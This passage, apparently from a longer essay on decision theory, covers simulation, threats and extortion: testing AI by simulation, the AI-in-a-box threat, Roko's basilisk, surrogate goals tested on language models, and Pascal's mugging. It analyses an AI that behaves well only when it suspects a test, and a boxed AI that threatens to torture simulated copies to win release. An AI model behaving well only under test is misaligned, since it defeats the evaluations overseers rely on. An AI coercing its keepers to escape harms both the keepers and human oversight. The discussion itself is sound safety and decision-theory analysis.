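*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds a cost to testing, which has been free in the cases so far. Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. But Bobble may have instructed it to steal the $150,000 that her savings would become. Without more information, Alice declines and neither gains anything.

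Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to simulate it, which costs her $7,000. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior, Bobble orders a theft 7% of the time. Alice runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. She expects to gain $16,250, and Bobble expects to gain $25,000. In another equilibrium, Bobble usually orders a theft, and Alice walks away without running the simulation.

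If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice wouldn't run it any more often, but Bobble would steal less, about 1% of the time. Alice has to check just often enough to remove Bobble's temptation to steal, and that rate doesn't depend on what checking costs her.

Being able to simulate can also hurt the simulator. In another of the paper's games, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if simulation is impossible. If simulation is free and the simulator always uses it, the other player can choose a move to which the simulator's best response gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. The selective threatener has this weakness because it may keep its fleet at home if the copies refuse. However, the model assumes that a simulator always does what is best for itself after simulating, so it doesn't cover an actor that would punish a refusal even if that left it worse off.

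### Simulations inside simulations

The recursive device described earlier shows two agents a simulation of the game they are about to play, in which the simulated agents have also watched a simulation, and so on. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. The agents in the deepest simulation have nothing to watch, like players in the first round. Those one level up have seen one round, and the real agents play last, after seeing all the earlier rounds.

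If the device runs each further simulation with probability *p*, any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs as in a repeated game where each round counts for *p* times as much as the one before. This holds even though only the real agents' moves affect the payoffs here, while every round counts in the repeated game. The real agents watch exactly *k* simulations with probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*), which is also the weight of round *k* + 1 in the repeated game.

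In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and *p* is 0.99. An agent about to move knows how many simulations it has watched, but not whether anyone is watching it. It assigns a 1% probability to being real. If it is real, defecting gains it 2. If it is simulated, defecting will make the real agents defect, which lowers its real counterpart's payoff by 2. On average, defecting lowers the real agent's payoff by 1.96.

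This calculation avoids the dispute about the Sleeping Beauty problem because an agent sees any given number of simulations at most once. The agent therefore isn't absentminded when it moves, and most methods of assigning self-locating credences give the same 1%. The calculation also doesn't require a particular view of Newcomb's problem, because a simulated agent's move causes the real agents' response.

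The same mechanism supports the extortion described earlier, in which one agent must let the other exploit it whenever the count of simulations is a multiple of ten. With these payoffs, the victim averages about 2.7 and the extorter about 3.2. The victim has a reason to accept this because it would get only 1 from mutual defection. If *p* is close enough to 1, the extorter can demand so much more that the victim gets barely more than 1. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

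Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to improve outcomes in practice, because people would use it voluntarily and only if they expected to gain. But a victim who averages 2.7 instead of 1 still gains, so voluntary participation doesn't rule out extortion. The inhabitants in the tribute example have even less protection, because nobody asked them whether they wanted to be simulated.

Cooperation also requires that the agents not know the maximum number of simulations. If they know the device can run at most three, a pair that has watched three knows it is real and defects. A pair that has watched two can then expect defection whatever it does, so it defects too, and so on down to the deepest simulation. The same thing happens in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

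### Could an agent tell that it was in a simulation?

All of these models depend on agents being unable to tell simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider two objections to this assumption.

One objection is that undetectable simulation is impossible in principle, perhaps because a simulated mind can't be conscious and a conscious agent can tell that it is conscious. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this objection fails for AI agents, though they offer nothing new about human minds. An AI receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same stream. Even if some future conscious AI could always tell whether it was in a simulation, many simpler programs can't. They therefore think we should ask which agents can be simulated undetectably, and for which tasks.

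The objection matters more for human inhabitants. One who was sure that copies aren't conscious would conclude from her own consciousness that she was an original. She would then be in the same position as if the outside actor had predicted her conduct without using copies. In that position, causal and evidential theorists both pay a selective threatener.

The other objection is that undetectable simulations are impossible *in practice*, perhaps because a capable agent could always find an experiment that exposes them. Kovarik and colleagues think whether an agent can detect a simulation depends on how much it interacts with the world. In their example, Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does. They each send a program to a trusted third party, Cecile, who runs the recursive simulation and donates what the top-level programs choose, up to $100,000 each. The programs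 see only a list of numbers, so if Cecile's computer is secure, they can't tell which run is real. If the programs had to donate through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

Some software already behaves differently when it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues mention Volkswagen cars that lowered their emissions when they detected an emissions test, and computer viruses that try to recognize antivirus companies' decoy machines. Recent AI models, when tested, often write that they may be in a test. More advanced AI could make tests more realistic but could also be better at recognizing them, and it isn't clear which will improve faster.

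An agent can pass every test without being able to recognize every test. Suppose again that *g* is 1 and *b* is 4, and that half the time a released agent notices something that could never appear in a test. Its best rule is to act well unless it notices this. It then passes every test, acts badly half the time after release, and gets 2.5 on average. More tests don't change this result. The tester is better off if the only signs of which situation the agent is in appear in the tests, because an agent that sees none then has reason to think it has been released and may act badly in a test that looks real.

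Chen and colleagues prove that tests can still catch some hostile agents that have weaker clues. If everything an agent might see after release has at least some minimum probability of appearing in a test, enough tests will catch nearly all agents that would rather stay unreleased than behave well. *Friend or Foe* (2025) instead limits the harm a possibly hostile AI can do by restricting its information and discretion.

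In the tribute example, detecting the simulation would help the inhabitants. They could refuse whenever they might be copies and pay only when they were certain they weren't. If the originals could always tell that they were originals, they would lose nothing to a selective threatener, because the copies' refusal would keep the fleet at home. They would lose only 10 shiploads to a fixed threatener. If the raiders found out about this strategy, they would have no reason to trust the forecast. A hostile AI that behaves well only under test uses the same strategy.

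## Is giving in to an outside threat ever reasonable?

Many people who discuss these cases think an agent should refuse every threat, even if the agent might be a copy. Much of their discussion goes back to the case of the AI sealed in a box, which Stuart Armstrong posted to an online forum in 2010.

### The AI in the box

In Armstrong's original version, the keeper is a man named Dave, who talks to the AI through a text-only terminal and is about to leave without releasing it. The AI threatens to create several million perfect copies of him and have each relive his last five minutes. If a copy decides not to release the AI, the AI will torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

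As in Elga's case, whoever makes the threat controls the copies and gains if the original gives in. But Dr. Evil's surrender would save the Earth, while Dave would be freeing an AI that has just threatened to torture millions of people. Dave can also switch off the AI, whereas Dr. Evil has no way to shut down the Philosophy Defense Force. And Elga stipulates that the Force never sends false messages, while Dave has to decide whether to believe the AI, though Armstrong also asks readers to consider a version in which they know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy.

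The AI may well be bluffing, since several billion years of simulated torture would take a lot of computing power, and a typed conversation hardly seems enough to reconstruct a mind. But these reasons are weaker if Dave is himself a copy. The AI would then have chosen what he believes about its hardware, and he wouldn't notice if he were a poor copy because he would have no original to compare himself with.

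If Dave believes there are three million copies of him, then by the indifference principle his credence that he is the original should be about one in three million. If he cares only about himself, he should apparently release the AI, since a copy who tries to release it avoids the torture without freeing anything. But the original Dave would reason the same way, so he would release the AI.

### The argument for refusing

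Yudkowsky replied that he would always press the reset button, so he would never be in this situation. Wei Dai pointed out that a reset might come too late, because the AI could already have tortured the copies who refused. Yudkowsky explained that speed didn't matter, because an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know that he would respond to the threat by switching it off. It would therefore have no reason to make the threat or carry it out.

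Some simple algebra shows what this argument requires. Let *q* be the threatener's credence that its target will give in, *G* what it gains in that case, and *C* what it loses if the target refuses. The threat is worth making if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, that is, if

*q* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If *G* is 100 and *C* is 5, the threat is worth making whenever the target has more than about a 5% chance of giving in. If the threatener would instead lose 100 from a refusal, the figure rises to 50%. So it matters that Yudkowsky would press reset and not just say no. But his reply may be weak against an AI that expects to stay in its box until somebody deletes it, because such an AI has little to lose, and even a small chance of success could make the threat worthwhile.

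The argument for refusing is strongest against an outside actor that has run an accurate simulation, because that actor can be almost certain that the target will refuse. It is weaker against an actor that relies on guesswork. Suppose the selective threatener in the tribute example forecasts correctly with probability *r*, whatever the inhabitants' policy is. If they refuse, the fleet comes by mistake with probability 1 − *r* and they lose 100 shiploads of grain, so their expected loss is 100 × (1 − *r*). If they pay, their expected loss is 10*r*. Refusing is better only if *r* is above about 0.91, which is close to the 0.9 threshold for the chance that the threatener is selective at all.

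A threatener may also punish a refusal even when it gains nothing directly. An AI that escaped from its box in some other way could torture copies of the people who had refused to free it. Other AIs with similar goals might do so on its behalf, to make people more afraid of refusing. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann warns that a firm commitment never to give in makes threateners worse off, and so may give them a reason to punish agents for adopting it. He doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks such commitments might still be valuable.

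### Who commits first?

The inhabitants refuse a selective threatener because it will then leave them alone, but they give in to a fixed one because it threatens them whatever they choose. This gives a selective threatener a reason to become fixed. If the raiders swear to visit every town and burn any that refuses, whatever the forecast says, the towns do better by handing over their grain. A town that foresees this might swear to refuse even raiders who have taken such an oath, hoping to deter them from taking it. If both sides have already sworn, the town burns and the raiders get no grain.

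Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes consequentialists, roughly agents who decide by looking at the consequences of their acts, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do, and may commit before it understands what it is committing to.

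*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an example of how refusing to accept less than a fixed amount can backfire. Two agents must agree on how to split $100, or neither gets anything. An agent that would find it unbearable to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but if two such agents meet, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, warns that being able to make credible commitments could help AIs cooperate but could also let them lock in incompatible demands.

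A commitment influences other agents only if they learn about it. Dai asked why anyone would bother to verify an opponent's commitment to carry out a threat, when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't commit. Someone answered that the opponent might also have committed to punishing anyone who refused to check. Dai replied that this second commitment raises the same question, because the target would need some reason to believe in it before checking.

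This problem is worse when the threatener is outside the simulation. The threatener can learn how the inhabitants behave by studying copies of them, but they can't study the threatener. They have only the wording of the demand, and a selective threatener would naturally claim to be fixed. So the threatener can see that the inhabitants are committed to refusing, but they can't see whether it is committed to punishing them. That favors refusing, unless the inhabitants have independent evidence that the threatener ignores forecasts, such as a history of burning towns that everyone knew would refuse.

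### Threats and offers

When Yudkowsky discussed Armstrong's case, he thought the right rule was obviously to ignore all blackmail but respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, though he said he didn't know how to derive this rule. Part of the difficulty is deciding which demands are threats.

Miller and colleagues consider an AI that makes itself a poor target by publicly changing its goals so that it hates giving in to blackmail. They point out that the AI would need a definition of blackmail, because a barista also withholds a café latte until she is paid $3.95. An AI that refused all such demands couldn't buy anything.

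The natural way to distinguish threats from offers is to use a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened if the other party hadn't tried to influence you. The raiders would have stayed at home and the town would have kept its grain, so their demand for tribute is a threat because it leaves the town worse off whether it pays or refuses. The barista is making an offer, since someone who turns down the latte is no worse off than if the café had been closed.

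This test doesn't settle every case. The two agents splitting $100 would get nothing without a deal, so by this baseline even a demand for $80 is an offer. Miller and colleagues think such a demand comes close to blackmail, and if the baseline is an equal split, it looks like a threat. Critics also see no reason in decision theory to treat doing nothing as special. Someone who offers a paperclip maximizer 100 paperclips when he could have made 1,000 might equally be described as threatening to withhold 900.

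Whether a demand is extortion can also depend on motive. Suppose an AI is already torturing a billion people and offers to stop in return for something. If it started because it enjoys torture, the torture would continue without a deal, and accepting could benefit both sides. If it started in order to have something to bargain with, the offer is extortion. An AI might also have made itself enjoy torture long ago so that its later demands would count as offers rather than extortion.

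The baseline is especially unclear for copies, because they might never have existed without the host's scheme. Suppose a host promises a long and happy life to every copy that obeys and painlessly deletes the rest. The deleted copies may be no worse off than if they had never existed, but they are much worse off than if they had gone on living the lives they thought they had. The originals don't have this problem, since they would have existed anyway.

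A policy-based theorist can avoid much of this by asking how often people would make a demand of her if she always refused it, and how often if she always accepted. She doesn't need a definition of blackmail to do this. If everyone knew that she never paid for coffee, baristas would stop serving her, which would be a loss to her, whereas selective raiders would stay away if everyone knew that she never paid tribute. She still has to predict how other agents would respond to her policy.

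### Schwarz's one-dollar blackmailer

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that asking which policy is best gives the wrong answer to someone who is already facing blackmail. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't protect you later. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, as he understands it, you should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. He objects that you are already facing it, and nothing you do now can change that.

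He admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees, but he disputes the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Of two people facing the blackmailer, the one who pays does far better than the one who refuses. Refusers do better only if you also count the people the blackmailer left alone, and even that depends on the environment, since somebody could set out to punish followers of functional decision theory.

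A policy-based theorist might not refuse in this example. Suppose ruin would be as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in a thousand. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs at most $1. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. If he is that accurate, the theorist still disagrees with Schwarz.

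A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that if the blackmailer is accurate enough, the cases in which refusers do worse hardly ever happen. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. But he rejects this as the right test, and prefers to ask which theory gives better results in a wide range of situations, however they arose.

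A forum user called dxu gives a more interesting reply, pointing out that the story never establishes that the person facing the blackmailer is real. She might be a hypothetical person the blackmailer is imagining in order to decide whether to act. In that case, her refusal keeps the real person safe. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

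That is a reasonable answer if the blackmailer forecasts by studying people's habits. Inhabitants can't give it if they know that an outside actor bases its forecast on conscious copies, because they might be copies themselves. Schwarz's objection is therefore much weaker in this scenario. However, dxu's reply no longer depends on policy-based theory, since a causal theorist who cares about the original can also see that a copy's refusal would prevent the threat.

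Schwarz also proposes that having different preferences can discourage blackmail. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to give in, and her refusal is rational under causal decision theory. Blackmailers who know this about her will leave her alone. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason. The disadvantage is that a proud town would also refuse a fixed threatener, and lose 100 shiploads of grain where a less proud town would lose 10.

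### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user named Roko posted a more elaborate threat, now known as *Roko's basilisk* after a mythical creature that can kill with its stare, to the same forum as Armstrong. Roko argued that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might one day punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't worked to create it. The AI couldn't causally influence the past, but people who expected the punishment might work harder, and the AI would exist sooner. In the usual telling, it would punish simulated copies of these people, so nobody who had read the argument could be sure of escaping by dying first.

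The argument needs all of these assumptions:

- The AI will exist, and it will be able to reconstruct particular people, perhaps long after their deaths.
- People today have a reason to care about the reconstructions, either for the copies' own sake or because they might be copies themselves.
- People today can predict the AI well enough that their expectations depend on what it will really do.
- The AI will carry out the punishment once it exists, although by then nothing it does can make it exist any sooner.
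- People who expect to be punished will help the AI instead of refusing.

Yudkowsky rejected the argument. He held that a friendly AI would have no incentive to punish anybody after its own creation, and that people don't know enough about the future AI for this sort of blackmail to work. The second objection is probably the stronger one. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate model of the person choosing, so the prediction varies with the choice. Here the people making the prediction know almost nothing about the AI, because nobody has designed it. Whether they fear it depends on what they read on a forum, so their fear will be the same whether or not the AI eventually punishes anyone. The AI therefore gains nothing by punishing them, and a benevolent AI has a strong reason not to.

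Even if people could predict the AI accurately, they could refuse to help. An AI that punished only where the threat of punishment had worked would then have no reason to punish them. Someone who thinks she might already be one of the reconstructions does have a selfish reason to obey, just as Dave does. But she would need a reason to believe that an AI would run such simulations, and this is less likely because the AI would gain nothing from running them.

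The forum's reaction didn't show that the argument was sound, though people often tell the story that way. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. Roko had mentioned that somebody was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky didn't want others to obsess over it. He also worried that some variant of the argument might work. The ban made the post far more famous, but reports of widespread panic seem to have been exaggerated. According to a 2015 account by Rob Bensinger, Roko had presented the scenario as a reason not to build such an AI.

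### Rewarding the copies who refuse

A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's case suggested that Dave could counter the threat with simulations of his own. Dave resolves that if he ever builds a safe superintelligence, he will have it use a large part of a galaxy's resources to simulate people in exactly his situation. Any of them who refuse to release the boxed AI will get a surprise party and then a blissful life. Since the boxed AI has only the computing power that fits in its box, the rewarded copies should vastly outnumber the tortured ones. Dr. Evil's protective brains in vats work similarly, but he has to make them before the threat arrives.

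This defense depends on whether Dave will succeed. Let *p* be his credence that he will, *R* the value of the reward and *T* the cost of the torture, and suppose a copy who gives in gets neither. If the rewarded copies will exist, Dave is almost certainly one of them. If they won't, he is almost certainly one of the copies the boxed AI will torture for refusing. Elga's indifference principle doesn't change the relative likelihood of these two possible worlds. If Dave cares only about himself and leaves their likelihoods unchanged, refusing is worth about

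*pR* − (1 − *p*)*T*,

so he should refuse only if *p* is greater than *T* / (*R* + *T*). If torture is nine times as bad as the reward is good, he needs to be more than 90% sure that he will succeed, and adding more rewarded copies doesn't help.

The self-indication assumption, which favors worlds containing more people with your experiences, gives a different result. If there are *m* tortured copies and *k* rewarded ones, Dave should refuse whenever *pkR* is greater than *mT*. With three million tortured copies and three trillion rewarded ones, a 1% chance of success is easily enough to justify refusing, even if torture is nine times as bad as the reward is good.

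The person who proposed this defense acknowledged that it fails for someone who thinks suffering matters overwhelmingly more than happiness. Another weakness is that the boxed AI could make the same kind of promise, saying that if it ever escapes, it will use a galaxy's resources to punish everyone who refused to free it. Each side would then be relying on computers it doesn't yet have.

### Redirecting the threat

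Another defense is to try to make threats harmless if they happen. An agent can adopt a *surrogate goal*, so that threats will target that goal instead of the things the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann described it in a blog post in 2017.

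In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, so the change doesn't protect her money. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless metal ball instead of killing her.

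The raiders in the tribute example could threaten to sink some of their own cargo instead of threatening to burn the town. If they would lose as much by sinking the cargo as by attacking, and the inhabitants are equally likely to give in to either threat, the raiders are no worse off switching threats. If the inhabitants then refuse, their town survives.

Baumann sets out several conditions for this to work. The surrogate goal shouldn't affect what Alice does when nobody is threatening her, which is why he picks an object that almost never occurs naturally. It should also be separate from her original goals. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, for example, Bob could attack both goals by threatening to kill her. And threatening the surrogate goal should be about as attractive as threatening the original one. If platinum is too expensive, Bob will go back to threatening Alice's life,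 and if it is too cheap, he will threaten her more often. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that each side may have private information about how attractive the two threats are, which makes the threats harder to match.

Bob also has to believe that Alice has really changed. It is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it, because afterward she has a reason to keep quiet about the sphere. Baumann suggests that advanced AIs might check each other's goals by running faithful simulations. The copies that expose inhabitants to threats could then also convince an outside actor that threatening the surrogate goal would work.

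Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, doubted that a surrogate goal would be stable. Once Alice truly cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect herself from threats involving them, or to remove the first one. Baumann replies that she could also make herself care about keeping her new goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its goals. It could adopt a policy of treating threats about spheres as seriously as threats to its life, and follow that policy because of its original goals.

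### Trying it with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could follow such a policy. The surrogate goal was to prevent other people from burning their own money. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then corrected and filtered them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version of the threat, the company will spread damaging rumors about his restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it will instead burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would do something irrelevant, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

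The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared the rates. They tried four methods:

- *Simple prompting* gave the model an explanation of surrogate goals and told it to adopt one.
- *Three-step prompting* used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.
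- *Three-step prompting with trained translation* added extra training for the rewriting step.
- *Fine-tuning* trained the model directly on examples of the desired responses. The researchers did this only with GPT-3.5, usually training on 69 scenarios and testing on the other 32.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, and three-step prompting did nearly as well. Simple prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and three-step prompting also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, as intended.

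The researchers then checked whether the new goal affected behavior when nobody was making a threat. They wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning, for example in a bush fire. These are the approximate changes in how often the models chose to do so:

| Method | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step prompting | 1–5 percentage points |
| Simple prompting, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
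| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and three-step prompting had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of ability. Simple prompting noticeably lowered some models' scores, including those of Claude 3 Opus, mostly because it refused to answer more often. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall because it has the fewest side effects. The method worked less well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

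The experiment also partly shaped the models' ordinary behavior. Some models initially seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats. The researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied and sensible responses before testing any surrogate goal. The models are also several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse.

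Most importantly, the experiments had no real threatener. They show that a language model can treat a harmless threat much as it treats a harmful one, but they don't test whether an outside actor would believe this about the model and then choose to make the harmless threat.

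## What if many possible outside parties want different things?

The raiders and the boxed AI tell their targets what they want. Now suppose the inhabitants have received no message. They only suspect that someone outside their world is watching, and they have to guess what that party wants them to do.

Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003. If nobody can be certain their world isn't simulated, everyone has to consider that a host might reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards and perhaps in an afterlife. The hosts may be simulated too, so they face the same uncertainty. Even a civilization with nobody outside it couldn't be sure of that, so it might also have a selfish reason to behave well. Bostrom thinks this would strengthen everybody else's reason to behave well, in a "truly virtuous circle".

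The circle is virtuous only if hosts tend to reward what we would call good behavior. If they preferred cruelty, the same reasoning would give every civilization a selfish reason to be cruel. In 2025, Bostrom mentioned that hosts might share our standards because they might be descended from people who held them. He thinks this makes the idea only a little more credible.

### Advice for people who may be watched

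In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) tries to work out what the inhabitants should do. He starts from the premise that you should average over the worlds you might be living in, weighted by how likely each one is, so the possibility of a simulation can affect your decision even if you think it is improbable. To guess what hosts want, he looks at why people make simulations today. Some hosts would be interested in history, but perhaps the vast majority would want entertainment.

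He imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run for one guest from the future. It lasts a single night and contains little beyond the building. If the visitor wanders off into the city, the host may erase the other guests and put simulated people in the street instead. A guest who knew this would try to keep the visitor at the party and wouldn't bother saving for retirement. Nobody knows anything so specific, but Hanson argues that the likely kinds of simulation may still push our decisions in certain directions on average:

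| If hosts tend to... | then, other things being equal, you should... |
|---|---|
| run simulations that cover only part of history | care less about the distant future and live more for today |
| fill in faraway people with crude programs | care less about how your acts affect the rest of the world |
| simulate turning points in history | expect to be near one, and try to take part |
| want entertainment | be dramatic |
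| play the parts of famous people | keep the famous people around you happy and interested in you |
| reward and punish people for how they lived | live in a way the hosts would praise |

Most of this advice assumes that simulations are partial. Hanson thinks that if every simulation faithfully reproduced all of human history, including the future, the possibility of living in one would matter only to people who want to influence the unsimulated world or be well thought of there.

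The recommendations can also conflict. Hanson lists violence as one way to be dramatic, but a host who judges people morally might punish it. Such a host might also disapprove of someone who stopped caring about strangers on the theory that they were probably fake.

That theory requires a lot of partial simulations. A full simulation of human history would contain about 100 billion people, so Bostrom calculates that simulations of one person's life would have to be about 100 billion times as common as full ones for most simulated people to live in them. In the 2025 FAQ, he writes that Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go but are quite weak, and that other considerations partly counterbalance or outweigh them.

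### The many-gods objection

One could go further than Bostrom and argue that such considerations cancel out completely. For every possible host who would punish an act, there is another who would reward it. Since the inhabitants have no idea which exists, they should ignore both.

This resembles a standard objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that you should believe in God because you would gain infinite happiness if God exists and lose little if he doesn't. The objection is that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish you for believing in the wrong one and some who would admit only atheists to heaven.

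The forum post *Pascal's wager re-examined* tries to revive the wager by replacing God with a host. *Pascal's wager re-examined* multiplies these estimates:

- 0.99 that we live in a simulation
- 0.5 that the host runs it for entertainment
- 0.5 that the host wants glory inside it
- 0.25 that the host has chosen Christianity as the means
- 0.1 that the host will keep the promises about heaven and hell

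The product is about 0.6%. If the afterlife lasted long enough, that would be enough to outweigh everything else in a person's life.

The first number is too high for anyone who takes the other two possibilities in Bostrom's argument seriously. But lowering it to 0.1 would still leave a product of about 0.06%, so the rival hosts are the bigger problem. The post itself says the argument gives no reason to prefer Christianity to Islam. A commenter adds that a host petty enough to want worship might punish people who worship only because they have worked out that someone is running the simulation, since this would spoil the game. Another commenter doubts that a game's programmer would build a heaven for characters whose only service was to flatter the player.

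### Why near-balance isn't enough

Cancellation requires the two sides to balance exactly. Suppose an act, such as building a temple, costs you the equivalent of one happy day. Let *p* be your credence in a host who would reward the act with *V* happy days, and *q* your credence in a host who would take away the same amount. The act is then worth

(*p* − *q*)*V* − 1.

If *p* and *q* are equal, building the temple just loses you a day. But suppose *p* is 0.001000001 and *q* is 0.001, so that they differ by one part in a billion. The result then depends on the stakes:

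| Reward or punishment (*V*) | Value of building the temple, in happy days |
|---|---|
| 1 million days | −0.999 |
| 1 billion days | 0 |
| 1 trillion days | +999 |

If the rewards and punishments are of different sizes, what has to balance is the probability of each multiplied by its size.

The inhabitants know nothing that favors *p* or *q*, but that doesn't justify assuming the two are equal. Weatherson's distinction between risk and uncertainty applies here again. If the difference could be anything from minus one in a billion to plus one in a billion, then with a trillion days at stake, the temple could be worth anything from about −1,001 to +999 days, so the inhabitants still can't tell whether to build it.

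*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an extreme case. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Even 3↑↑↑3, which is far smaller, is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s in it.

Even if you think the threat is almost certainly empty, it is hard to give it a probability low enough to offset the number of victims. If you judge a claim's likelihood by the length of its description, a few extra symbols make the claim only slightly less likely but the number of victims vastly larger. Yudkowsky points out that the many-gods objection handles infinite rewards more easily, because one can argue that infinities are all the same size and cancel out. With finite stakes, any tiny difference left after canceling would dominate the decision.

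In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

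A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that opposite possibilities cancel out. Typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause enormous suffering outside our world, but nobody avoids typing them, because typing them might just as well prevent such suffering. Someone replies that the mugger's case is different because he has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The inhabitants have received no such statement, so their situation is more like the typing example. But the possibilities would no longer cancel out if the inhabitants had even slight evidence about what hosts tend to want.

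### Limiting the stakes, or ignoring small chances

One way to stop tiny differences from dominating is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, which is called *bounded utility*. If nothing could be worth more than a million happy days, the temple in the example would never be worth building, whatever a host might do.

Capping value in this way causes problems near the limit. Suppose someone's prospects are worth 999,999 on a scale that stops at a million. No improvement can then be worth more than 1 to her. She would turn down any gain, even happy lives for a trillion more people, if it came with a two-in-a-million chance of losing everything she had. Near a lower limit, she would accept an enormous extra harm for a tiny chance of escaping a bad outcome. Her choices could also depend on how well life was going in distant galaxies she couldn't affect, because happiness there would count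 toward the limit.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *timid*, meaning that it permits you to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is *reckless*, meaning that it tells you to give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain.
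- It allows A to be better than B, and B to be better than C, without A being better than C.

Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to start paying for a party in case your lottery ticket wins tomorrow.

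Pascal is reckless in this sense when he gives up his wallet. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) defines *fanaticism* as the view that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better. A fanatic who suspected that hosts existed would have to spend her life looking for slight differences between *p* and *q*.

Another option is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests there may be a principled reason to do this, though the choice of threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary. The threshold also can't be very high. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream projects to protect the long-term future but not the case for wearing a seatbelt or voting.

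A threshold also makes the answer depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and you can think of a million kinds of host who would reward the temple, each with a probability of one in a hundred million. You would ignore every one of them if you considered them separately, but grouped together they have a probability of 1%, which is far above the threshold.

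Even a threshold that avoided these problems wouldn't restore cancellation in the temple example, because the probabilities *p* and *q* are both about one in a thousand and only the difference between them is tiny. The inhabitants would have to ignore tiny *differences* in probability, which would also mean ignoring the difference a seatbelt makes to the risk of any one journey.

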